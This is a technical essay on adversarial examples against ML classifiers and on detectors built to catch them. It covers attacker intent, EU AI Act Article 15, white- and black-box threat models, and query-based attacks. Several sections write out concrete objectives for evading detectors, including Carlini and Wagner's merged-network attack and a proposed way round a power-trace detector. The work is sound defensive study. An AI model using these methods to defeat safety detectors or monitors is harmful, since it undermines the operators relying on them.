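The chance of success is 1% with one draft, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Real drafts by one person would resemble each other, so the true figures would probably be lower. The formula doesn't include the applicant's motive, so a fraudster who tried the same drafts would have the same chance.

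Selection isn't enough unless it favours errors. A bank customer who photographs a cheque five times and sends the sharpest picture is also choosing an input for its effect on the software, but this choice makes an error less likely. Someone who wants an error will select inputs that make one more likely, but selection can also favour errors when nobody wants one, as the applicant's case shows.

The second premise also depends on how strong the selection is. If someone chooses among $k$ ordinary inputs, the chance that the chosen input causes an error is at most $k \cdot e$, however they choose. With an error rate $e$ of one in a million and $k = 100$ inputs, that chance is at most one in 10,000. An average-case test therefore gives a useful bound against weak selection, but none against an attacker who follows the gradient to inputs that ordinary use would almost never produce.

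Past frequencies can mislead even when no attacker is choosing the inputs. *SoK* (2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, lists concept drift, a change in the data over time, among the accidental failures. But drift happens without anyone searching for the system's mistakes.

The wish to do harm matters more to the conclusion than to either premise, because harm depends on what errors cost as well as how often they happen. Suppose 99 in 100 of a system's errors cost £1 and the remaining one costs £10,000. The average error costs about £101, so an attacker who always causes the £10,000 error does about 99 times as much damage per error. The attacker need not be malicious, since a thief might choose the same errors because they pay best. Motive is mainly useful because it helps predict which errors a person will look for, how much effort they will spend, and whether they will start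 again after the operator fixes a weakness.

### Errors that nobody aimed for

The three claims give different answers for inputs that the word "adversarial" tends to lump together:

| Input | Selected for its effect | Error wanted | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph that a model happens to misread | No | No | No |
| The same photograph, picked by a researcher for a hard test set | Yes | Yes | No |
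| White trailer that a car's vision system takes for sky | No | No | No |
| Simulated particle collisions that physicists altered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower's disguised prose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Portrait cloaked against face recognition | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Altered image in an authorised security test | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same altered image, sent by a criminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

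The top two rows concern one file. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "natural adversarial examples" as an unintended failure and attribute them to hard negative mining, the search for examples that a model gets wrong. So someone selected these photographs, but nobody altered them. That puts them outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, although an attacker could select an unaltered photograph in the same way. A high error rate on such a collection is also a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, because the collectors left out photographs that the model classified correctly.

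A detector should reject an unaltered photograph that the classifier would get wrong, whether a researcher or an attacker supplied it or it turned up by chance. It can look for signs that the classifier has low confidence or that the scene is unfamiliar. A detector trained to spot traces of pixel changes would find none in such a photograph.

An error that no attacker intended can be fatal. In May 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Karunanayake and colleagues, citing the accident investigators' report, write that the vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. They call the trailer a natural adversarial example, although it doesn't meet their own requirement of malicious intent. A useful detector would have handed control to the driver or slowed the car. It might have detected the error from a conflict with another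 sensor, but it couldn't have rejected every scene with a large bright area, because the car would then have stopped for real sky too.

### Adversarial examples without an attacker

Some particle physicists build adversarial examples even though they have little reason to fear attackers. They train networks on simulated particle collisions and apply them to real ones, so an error in the simulation can mislead the network. The usual checks compare each measured quantity, or feature, between simulated and real data, and then the linear correlations between pairs of features. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) asked how badly a network could fail if a simulation passed these checks but was still wrong.

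Their method, CONSERVAttack, uses the gradient of the loss to decide whether to raise or lower a feature's value. It then tries several changes in that direction and chooses the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \beta \Delta_F$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far the features' distributions have moved, $\Delta_F$ measures the relative change in the correlations, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two. The constraint applies to the whole dataset, not to each event. If a feature's value rises from 2 to 3 in one event and falls from 3 to 2 in another, its distribution stays the same, but the network's output may now be wrong for both events.

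In ten runs on a task that separates Higgs boson events from background, the attack changed the network's answer for an average of 89% of events. It changed 67.5% on a task that separates sprays of particles from two different sources. Bechtle and colleagues report that the distributions and correlations shifted very little, but they had no fixed threshold for an acceptable shift and judged partly by looking at plots.

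The physicists selected these inputs to cause errors, but nobody selects a faulty simulation's mistakes that way. Those mistakes don't depend on the weights of a network that someone trains afterwards, so the 89% shows how bad the problem could be but is little evidence of how bad it is likely to be. A weaker kind of selection does occur in practice, because physicists correct the discrepancies that their checks reveal, and the ones that the checks miss remain.

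Simulations are built without knowledge of the network, so Bechtle and colleagues also tested attacks made on other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. These changed about 70% of answers on the Higgs task. Adversarial training cut this to between 15% and 20%, and a separate detector, trained to tell altered events from clean ones, cut it to between 5% and 8%. The attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, which is fair when testing for simulation errors, since those can't react to a detector. But the results don't give an upper bound on the possible damage, because a search that took the detector into account might find changes the detector misses.

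The detector also raised false alarms. At strict thresholds on the second task, it accepted only about 80% of clean events. The average was nearly the same for real and simulated collisions. When Bechtle and colleagues trained the detector ten times, more clean events were flagged in two, three or four of the runs than chance would explain, so some clean events apparently resemble altered ones. A detector for this purpose should mark events for physicists to examine and help them estimate the uncertainty of their results. If physicists discarded every flagged event, they would lose about a fifth of the clean data and might bias the measurement.

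### Errors that protect someone

Stylometry identifies the author of a text from habits such as word choice and punctuation. A whistleblower who fears being identified this way can rewrite a document in a plainer style, pass it through machine translation, or imitate another writer. If the document keeps its meaning but the software now names the wrong author, it fits the definition of an adversarial example, because the prediction has changed even though the true author hasn't. Literary forgers and fraudsters use the same techniques.

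A whistleblower and a forger want different errors from software that identifies authors, so a detector can affect them differently even if it has no information about their motives. The whistleblower only needs to avoid being named, so the answer "author unknown" is a success for them. It is also a success for the software's operator if measured by robust accuracy with detection, which counts a rejected attack as a correct result. The forger needs the software to name a particular famous author, so a rejection defeats that plan.

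Rejecting the text is therefore usually the right response. It also protects bystanders. A whistleblower who imitates a colleague may mean no harm, but the colleague suffers if the software attributes the text to them. The harm to the whistleblower comes later, if the operator treats signs of disguise as grounds for a closer investigation. A detector can sometimes find those signs, such as a mix of two people's habits in an incomplete imitation or recognisable traces of repeated machine translation. An analyst who doesn't know which method the author used may not find them reliably.

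Image cloaking raises the same question for faces. People make small changes to their own photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition software can't link the pictures to them. Some cloaks are meant to fool the software when it compares the altered photograph with others. Others are meant to corrupt what the software learns if its operator collects the photograph for training. A detector that checks only the images submitted for identification comes too late to stop the second kind, because the software has already learned from the altered photographs and may misread an unaltered one. The operator would have to check the training photographs.

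Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a related case, 3D-printed eyewear that fools face recognition, and classify it as an attack. At a passport gate, the detector should reject the wearer's image and send the wearer to an officer, whatever the reason for the eyewear. The answer is less clear for a company that gathers strangers' photographs without their consent. A detector that found cloaked portraits would let the company discard them or try to undo the changes, defeating people's efforts to protect their privacy. What the detector should do depends on whether the company has any right to identify the people in the pictures, and the pixels contain no information about that.

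### The same pixels from a tester and a criminal

In an authorised security test, the operator pays someone to attack the system. The detector should flag the tester's inputs as it would a criminal's, since exempting them would prevent the test from measuring how well the detector catches attacks. Only the response should differ, because the operator has no reason to block the tester's account.

A detector that sees only the input often can't tell the two apart. Let $q_A(x)$ be the probability that an attacker sends the image $x$, and $q_T(x)$ the probability that a tester does. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a crafted image came from an attacker:

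$$\frac{\Pr(\text{attacker} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{tester} \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{attacker})}{\Pr(\text{tester})} \cdot \frac{q_A(x)}{q_T(x)}$$

If testers and criminals run the same attack software on the same kind of photographs, the last fraction equals 1 and the image adds no information about who sent it. Suppose testers send 900 crafted images in a month and criminals send 100. The chance that a given crafted image came from a criminal is 10%, however closely the detector examines it. To do better, the operator needs evidence from outside the image, such as the account that sent it, the test schedule or a record of the sender's earlier queries.

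A detector's main job is to help the operator decide whether to trust the classifier's answer. It can do this without information about the sender's intent, because the classifier's error is the same whether or not the sender is malicious. Knowing the intent helps the operator decide whom to block or report.

### Errors, faults and attacks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division in its requirements for high-risk systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the wording. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their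 use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

"Designed to cause" requires that someone selected the input and wanted an error, but not that they wanted to do harm. If software for identifying authors counted as high-risk, its provider would have to guard against whistleblowers as well as forgers. An unaltered photograph that a model happens to misread would fall under paragraph 4. The applicant's hundredth draft probably would too, since she designed it to get a pass rather than to cause a mistake, and the paragraph specifically mentions faults that arise from interaction with people. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning produces biased outputs that influence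 its later inputs, so the inputs come to depend on the system's behaviour even though nobody has selected them.

It is less clear who counts as an "unauthorised" third party. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that someone who sends a perturbed image needs no special privileges and submits it as a legitimate user would. By their count, seven of the eleven intentional failures break no technical access rule. If "unauthorised" meant "without permission to use the system", paragraph 5 would not cover attacks by registered customers. "Without permission to alter the system's behaviour" makes more sense, since it would count the customer as unauthorised but not the paid tester. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise takes Article 15 to cover deliberate interference by users as well as by third parties.

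The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, don't settle whether an attacker must mean harm. *Recital 76*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers to "malicious third parties", while the European Commission's *Recital 77* page describes much the same attacks but refers to "unauthorised third parties". Since the operative paragraph uses "unauthorised", a provider would be unwise to assume that it owes protection only against malicious attackers.

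Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial examples, which the Act places under cybersecurity. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) follows the Act in listing robustness against errors and faults and cybersecurity against adversarial attacks as separate duties. *Regulating AI Agents*, however, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. A provider that claims robustness under Article 15 could therefore mean either. The 2024 paper's list of duties also includes adversarial testing for systemic risks under Article 55(1), which requires some developers to carry out attacks themselves.

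Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the article's wording unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

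Some systems will have more time to comply or will face different rules. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may limit Article 15 for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Under the Omnibus, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

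## Attackers who know the model and the detector

Grosse and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. It caught none when Carlini and Wagner used the same attack method with knowledge of the detector's parameters. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

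Security researchers describe attackers by what they want, know and can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used this scheme to test malware detectors for PDF files. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) set out a fuller version. The 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, also sorts attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge.

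An attacker's goal may be to get an input past a system that otherwise works normally, to make the system useless for legitimate users, or to extract private information from it. Adding a detector can make a system easier to disrupt, because an attacker can send inputs that trigger more alarms than anyone has time to review. The goal also includes which inputs the attacker cares about and which wrong answer they need. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs, whereas Carlini and Wagner use it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

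Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can move the threshold slightly to catch inputs that only just cross the decision boundary. Their attacker therefore pushes the score as far past the boundary as the allowed changes permit.

An attacker's capability includes whether they can alter the training data or only the inputs to a trained system. Adversarial examples require access only to the inputs. Capability also includes limits on how the attacker can change an input, which for images means the perturbation budget. An attacker has less freedom to change a PDF file than an image, because removing content isn't feasible and adding content can change several measured features at once.

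Biggio and Roli divide knowledge of a model into four components. When attackers lack a component, they collect or build a substitute for it:

| Attacker | Training data | Input features | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), substitute data | Substitute | Known | Known | Substitute |
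| Limited knowledge (grey-box), substitute algorithm | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Substitute |
| "Zero knowledge" (black-box) | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute |

Even the attacker in the bottom row knows something about the model. Anyone attacking a model that classifies animals knows that its inputs are pixels and its training data are pictures of animals. Someone attacking a malware detector that watches programs run has to at least find out that it works this way, because inserting code that never runs would have no effect on it.

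### Knowing the classifier but not the detector

That table describes a single model. A defended system has a classifier and a detector, and an attacker may know one without the other. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker by what they know about the detector. The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both. Carlini and Wagner credit the three levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper has only two, perfect and limited.

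"Zero knowledge" has two different meanings. Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker knows almost nothing about the classifier but can send it inputs and see the labels or scores it returns. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier and sends no queries.

"Black-box" is no clearer. Biggio and Roli use it for the attacker who sends queries. Carlini and Wagner use it for the limited-knowledge attacker, who trains a substitute detector and never queries the real one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any attack that works without the model's internal parameters, including both a search guided by the model's scores and simply blurring the image. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses it for the defender, a customer who has licensed a model and can't see inside it. The attacker in that paper may be the model's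 owner and have all its parameters. A claim of "robustness to black-box attacks" needs to specify at least which component the attacker lacks and whether they can send queries.

### What a result at one level implies

An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it and run the attack they would have run anyway. Write $s_0$, $s_L$ and $s_P$ for the best success rates that a zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge attacker could achieve, with the same access to the classifier and the same perturbation budget. Then

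$$s_0 \le s_L \le s_P$$

Carlini and Wagner use this ordering to decide which tests are worth running. A detector needs no further testing if it fails against unaware attackers, since it will then fail against everyone, or if it withstands the best perfect-knowledge attack, and therefore all the others. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the detector catches unaware attacks but a perfect-knowledge attack gets through. On digits, Grosse and colleagues' detector failed to flag 1.5% of the images from the unaware attack, but the network labeled about half of those correctly, so the attack succeeded in under 1% of cases. The perfect-knowledge attack always succeeded. These results leave $s_L$ anywhere between 1% and 100%, and only an experiment can narrow the range.

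The inequality concerns the best possible attacks, but an experiment measures only the attack that somebody wrote. It can therefore prove that a detector can fail but not that it is secure, since an unsuccessful attack may just have been a poor one. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector based on random changes to the network, it still caught 60% of their attempts, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attack must be close to the best available for perfect-knowledge tests to give the "empirical upper bounds" that Biggio and Roli say they give on how much an attack can degrade a system.

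The ordering can also fail if the attackers differ in some other way. In Grosse and colleagues' design, the classifier and detector are one network, so an attacker without the detector's parameters doesn't have the classifier's either. Such an attacker could easily do worse than one who doesn't know about the detector but has a full copy of the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner therefore used as their baseline how well an attacker without parameters did against the undefended network.

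### One objective for two aims

A perfect-knowledge attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Let $d(x')$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ the threshold above which it rejects an image. The attacker adds a term for the detector to the smallest-change attack:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(d(x')-\tau,\,0)\big)$$

As before, $\ell$ measures how far the chosen wrong label is from being the model's top prediction. The new term is positive while the detector would reject the image and zero once it would accept it, so the attack then stops changing the image to evade the detector.

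Carlini and Wagner used this form against Feinman and colleagues' likelihood detector. They set $\tau$ so that an attacked digit had to look more ordinary than half of the training digits. They first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the result until the detector accepted it. The average L2 distance between the original and attacked digits rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change.

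The idea of adding a second aim is older than detectors of adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that give malicious files a high score $g$, and their attacker minimised

$$\hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $\hat g$ is the attacker's estimate of the score, the $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate files, and $k$ is a function that is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$, with $h$ setting how close counts. The sum estimates the density of legitimate files around $x$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. No detector was involved. A classifier's score is unreliable in regions where it had no training data, and an attack that follows the gradient can get stuck there, so the extra term pulls the search towards regions full of legitimate files. The resulting file should also look normal to an anomaly detector that measures density. The price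 is that the attacker may have to change more of the file.

When the detector is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merge the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive for suspect images, the extra class gets the score

$$(Z_D + 1)\cdot \max_i Z_i$$

Provided the highest class score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when $Z_D$ is above zero. Some invented scores show how it works:

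| Image | Cat | Truck | $Z_D$ | Extra class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | 3.0 | Accepted as a cat |
| Cat altered to fool the classifier only | 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 7.2 | Rejected |
| Cat altered to fool both | 5 | 6 | −0.1 | 5.4 | Accepted as a truck |

The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on the merged network with "truck" as the target label. The multiplication keeps the extra score about as large as the others. If the scores differed by several orders of magnitude, no value of the constant $c$ would balance the size of the change to the image against the attack's success, and the search would usually fail even when suitable images existed.

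How much the detector costs the attacker depends on how far the two aims conflict. Suppose that near some image both scores change linearly. The classifier moves towards the wrong label fastest along a unit vector $w$, and the suspicion score rises fastest along a unit vector $v$. If fooling the classifier alone takes a change of length $a$, then the shortest change that fools it equally well without raising suspicion has length

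$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad \rho = w \cdot v$$

when $\rho$ is positive, and simply $a$ otherwise. With $\rho = 0.5$ the attacker needs a change 15% longer, and with $\rho = 0.9$ one about 2.3 times as long. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph typically have a $\rho$ of about 0.02, which costs almost nothing. Real networks aren't linear, but the formula gives a reason to expect cheap evasion: a detector is expensive to evade only if nearly every change that fools the classifier also raises suspicion.

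### Trained detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested three detectors trained on adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues' detector is like Grosse and colleagues', but it is a separate network rather than an extra class in the classifier. The simple attacks in the table are the one-step fast gradient sign method and an attack that changes a few influential pixels. The other columns use the smallest-change attack. The distances are averages.

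| Detector | Images | Simple attacks caught | Stronger unaware attack caught | Perfect-knowledge attack | L2 change needed, without → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | Always succeeded | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98% | Always succeeded | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeated the detector | 0.169 → 0.227 |

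Metzen and colleagues' detector lost much of its accuracy even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on their own attack and found the training difficult and sensitive to its settings, so the 81% figure is for the best version they could produce. A detector that catches 99% of simple attacks may have learned to recognize only those attacks.

Defeating Metzen and colleagues' detector took a 34% larger change to the image, but the change was still too small to see. If it were spread evenly over the image, it would grow from about 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels out of 255. In the linear model, the 34% increase corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.67, and the 10% increase for Grosse and colleagues' detector corresponds to about 0.42. These detectors responded to some of the same changes as the classifier, but the attacker had plenty of others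 to use.

A detection network is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the classifier it protects. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that those relying on a trained detection network were the least effective.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows everything

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs leak because staff leave, opponents capture equipment and manufacturers publish manuals, and the defender often can't tell when this has happened. If only the key needs to stay secret, the defender can replace it quickly, whereas replacing the design may take years.

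Kerckhoffs allowed the defender a secret key, but perfect-knowledge tests of detectors leave the defender no secret at all. A network's parameters could be treated as its key, but they make a poor one. Retraining a network takes far more work than choosing a new password, and attacks made on a substitute network often work on the original, so an attacker may not need the parameters.

A more practical objection is that most attackers know much less. An operator that keeps a detector on its own servers doesn't release the parameters, so a detector that fails a perfect-knowledge test might still stop most attacks. If 10% of attackers had the parameters and always evaded detection, and the rest were unaware of the detector, Grosse and colleagues' detector would catch about 89% of attacks on digits ($0.9 \times 98.5\% = 88.7\%$), so discarding it would seem wasteful.

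That calculation treats the share of informed attackers as fixed, but it can rise quickly. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, which let people with little skill run attacks that experts designed. One person who works out how to evade a detector could distribute the method in the same way. Biggio and Roli also describe how spammers misspelt suspicious words and added words common in legitimate email to get past filters. In 2005 spammers moved the text into images, and when filters began to read the images, they added noise. They could do all this without knowing the filters' parameters.

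The history of spam also gives the objection some support. Image spam declined after peaking in 2006 and 2007, so defences that attackers could eventually evade may still have been worth having. A detector that fails a perfect-knowledge test can still be useful, but its protection depends on the attacker's ignorance, which the operator can't measure, or restore once it is lost. A claim that a detector recognises adversarial examples in general, and not only those from careless attackers, needs support from a perfect-knowledge test.

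### A detector with a secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, so a detector could use one. Kaul and colleagues built a detector that scales each pixel value to a whole number and replaces it with a neighbouring prime, rounding down or up according to a secret bit for that pixel. With two digits of precision, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

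The detector then compares the image's position among reference images in the classifier's hidden values with its position among them after the rounding. An attack should move the image towards the wrong class in the hidden values while barely moving it in the rounded version. A small trained classifier uses six numbers that summarise the mismatch to label the image as an attack or not. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 97% to 98% against most attacks that ignored the detector, but 85.7% against a simple blur.

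For the adaptive test, Kaul and colleagues gave the attacker everything except the secret bits $b$. The attacker guessed many versions of $b$ and maximised

$$\ell(f(x'),y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[C(x',x;b)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the true label, so it grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. $C$ measures how far the altered image is from the original, both in the hidden values and in the rounded version. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three collections of small images.

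The test follows Kerckhoffs's principle by withholding only the key, but the attack looks weak. Making the classifier mistake an image for a truck normally moves the hidden values, so the penalty $C$ conflicts with the attacker's first aim. The detector measures the mismatch between the two views, not that movement, and an attacker could minimise the detector's score directly, averaged over guessed bits. The 84% to 90% therefore measures the detector's performance against one indirect attack, and a better attack might lower it considerably.

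It is also unclear how much the secret contributes. With four digits of precision, neighbouring primes differ by at most 36, so each secret bit changes its pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness level out of 255. With eight digits, the difference is at most about two millionths, so an attacker who guessed every bit at random would compute almost the same rounded image as the defender. Yet accuracy against ordinary attacks stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% as the precision went from three digits to eight. Kaul and colleagues consider the secret prime scheme essential, because accuracy fell from 94% to 62% when they used evenly spaced steps instead. That drop is hard to reconcile with the steady accuracy across precisions unless the evenly spaced steps were much coarser, and the comparison changed the rounding, not the secrecy. Repeating the adaptive test with an attacker who has the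 secret bits would settle the question, since any drop in detection would measure how much the secret contributes.

The title promises provable detection, and the central theorem does give a lower bound on the mismatch for an attacked image:

$$2\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma - D)_+^2$$

The detector divides the image's nearest neighbours in the hidden values into a near group and a far group. Here $\gamma$ is the gap between the groups, $\theta$ is the share in the far group, and $D$ is the width of the neighbourhood in the rounded version. The subscript means that the bracket counts as zero when negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee when $\gamma$ is smaller than $D$. Both quantities depend on the altered image, which the attacker chooses, so the theorem explains why detection works when the gap is large but doesn't rule out an adversarial example with a small gap.

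### Measuring the power supply

A detector can also deny the attacker control by measuring something outside the model, such as power use. If an adversarial example produces unusual values inside the network, it should also produce unusual power use. Paul and Zuzak put a resistor in the supply line of a microcontroller and recorded the voltage across it while the chip computed a network's final layer. They filtered each trace and compared it with a stored trace from a legitimate input of the predicted class. On 318,400 image and speech inputs, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

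The published formula seems inconsistent with that record. The detector first collects $n$ similarity values from legitimate inputs, with average $\bar S$ and standard deviation $s$. A t-test then compares a new value with $\bar S$ by dividing the difference by $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 100$, as in the paper's check of the method, a value half a standard deviation from the average gives $t = 5$ and falls below the threshold of $p = 10^{-5}$. If legitimate values are normally distributed, about 62% of them lie at least that far from the average. The formula as written would therefore flag most legitimate inputs, so the software presumably did something else.

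Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew the method, the threshold and the detector's p-values. The attacker began with a strong attack on one representative image from each of two collections and reduced its strength until the detector stopped flagging the altered image. In every run, the classifier was giving the correct answer again by that point. The paper gives the number of runs as 20,500 in one sentence and 500 in another.

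In every run, this attacker computed changes solely to fool the classifier and then varied only their strength. In the linear model, this means moving back and forth along $w$ without looking for a direction that fools the classifier while keeping suspicion low. The experiment shows that weakening a standard attack doesn't evade the detector, but it doesn't test a perfect-knowledge attacker, who would add the power signal to the objective.

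The attacker can't compute a gradient through a resistor, but might not need to. If unusual power use comes from unusual values in the network, an attacker with the model's parameters could look for an image that gets the wrong label $t$ and also produces typical values for that label:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2\big)$$

Here $h(x')$ is the list of values in a chosen layer and $\mu_t$ is their average over genuine images of class $t$. The attacker could then run the best candidates on a microcontroller of the same type and keep any whose power trace passes. This fits Paul and Zuzak's description of the attacker, which includes a model owner who can't touch the customer's device but can buy the same chip.

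Their evidence that attacks produce unusual internal values doesn't show whether this would work. They altered images of the digit 0 so that the network read them as 6, and found that the final layer's values were far from the average for genuine 0s, but a genuine 6 would be far from that average too. To assess evasion, they would need to compare the altered images with genuine 6s, which they did for the power traces but not for the internal values. The altered images' power traces did differ from the stored trace for 6, but the attacks weren't designed to match it.

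## Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker who uses an online image service as a customer normally can't see the model's parameters. The attacker therefore can't compute a gradient and has to work by trial and error, sending an altered picture, looking at the answer, and altering the picture again. This search often takes thousands of queries, and the operator receives all of them.

### What scores and labels reveal

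Some services return a score for every label, and others return only the winning label. An attacker who sees the scores can track the margin, which is the gap between the score of the original label $y$ and the highest score among the others. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the score for label $t$. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for "cat" and 0.06 for "truck", a margin of 0.84. The attacker changes a few pixels, and the margin falls to 0.82. The label is still "cat", but the change helped, so the attacker keeps it and tries another. Other attacks compare the scores of many nearby pictures to estimate the gradient, then follow it much as a white-box attacker would.

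An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from slightly changing a cat photograph if the model answers "cat" both before and after. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so the attacker has to search there. A typical attack starts with a picture that the model already labels as something other than "cat", such as a photograph of a truck, and moves it towards the cat photograph in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer at "truck".

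Attackers who see only labels usually need more queries than those who also see scores. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran two versions of one attack on CIFAR-10, and the median search took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels alone. A more efficient label-only attack took 957 queries, so withholding scores doesn't prevent attacks. Commercial systems often withhold them anyway, for privacy and because phones have limited resources, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

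An operator can also distort the scores while leaving the label unchanged. Fu and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this type on ImageNet. The model's accuracy under attack was 61.7% when the attacker ignored the defence and 41.5% when the attack accounted for it. They propose a better distortion, but distorting scores does not affect an attacker who uses only labels.

Both searches need many similar queries. The attacker learns little about how the score changes near a picture by comparing it with a distant one, so they compare close neighbours. The final picture must also lie within the perturbation budget of the original, so at least the end of the search stays in a small region. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired photographs.

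### From one input to a sequence

Most of the detectors in the previous sections judged each input alone. Stateful detection compares each new query $x_t$ with the stored history $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$. A picture that looks ordinary by itself may be suspicious if it is the five-hundredth near-copy of another, so the detector doesn't need to find any trace of an attack in the picture. It can also raise an alarm before the attacker finds an adversarial example. In a search that starts from the cat photograph, the model may classify every query correctly until the last.

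The method can't detect transfer attacks, which need no search on the target, or stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that someone who sends unrelated photographs to a classifier with 92% accuracy should find an error after about 13 tries.

Error rates now depend on whether the operator counts single queries or a whole series of them. Suppose a detector flags each query in an attacker's search with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Over 1,000 queries, it will almost certainly raise at least one alarm, but the attacker will still get answers to about 990 of them. Similarly, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, an innocent customer who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, which is serious if the operator closes accounts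 after the first.

### Counting near neighbours

Chen and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first stateful defence against this kind of search. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector measures the distance from this list to those of the same user's earlier queries, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
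3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query and clears the user's history, and the operator closes the account.

Comparing pixels directly would be simpler, but moving a picture slightly sideways can change many pixels without changing what it shows. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to minimise

$$\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big)$$

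Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and a slightly altered copy, while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the second pushes those of unrelated pictures away from each other until they are at least $m$ apart.

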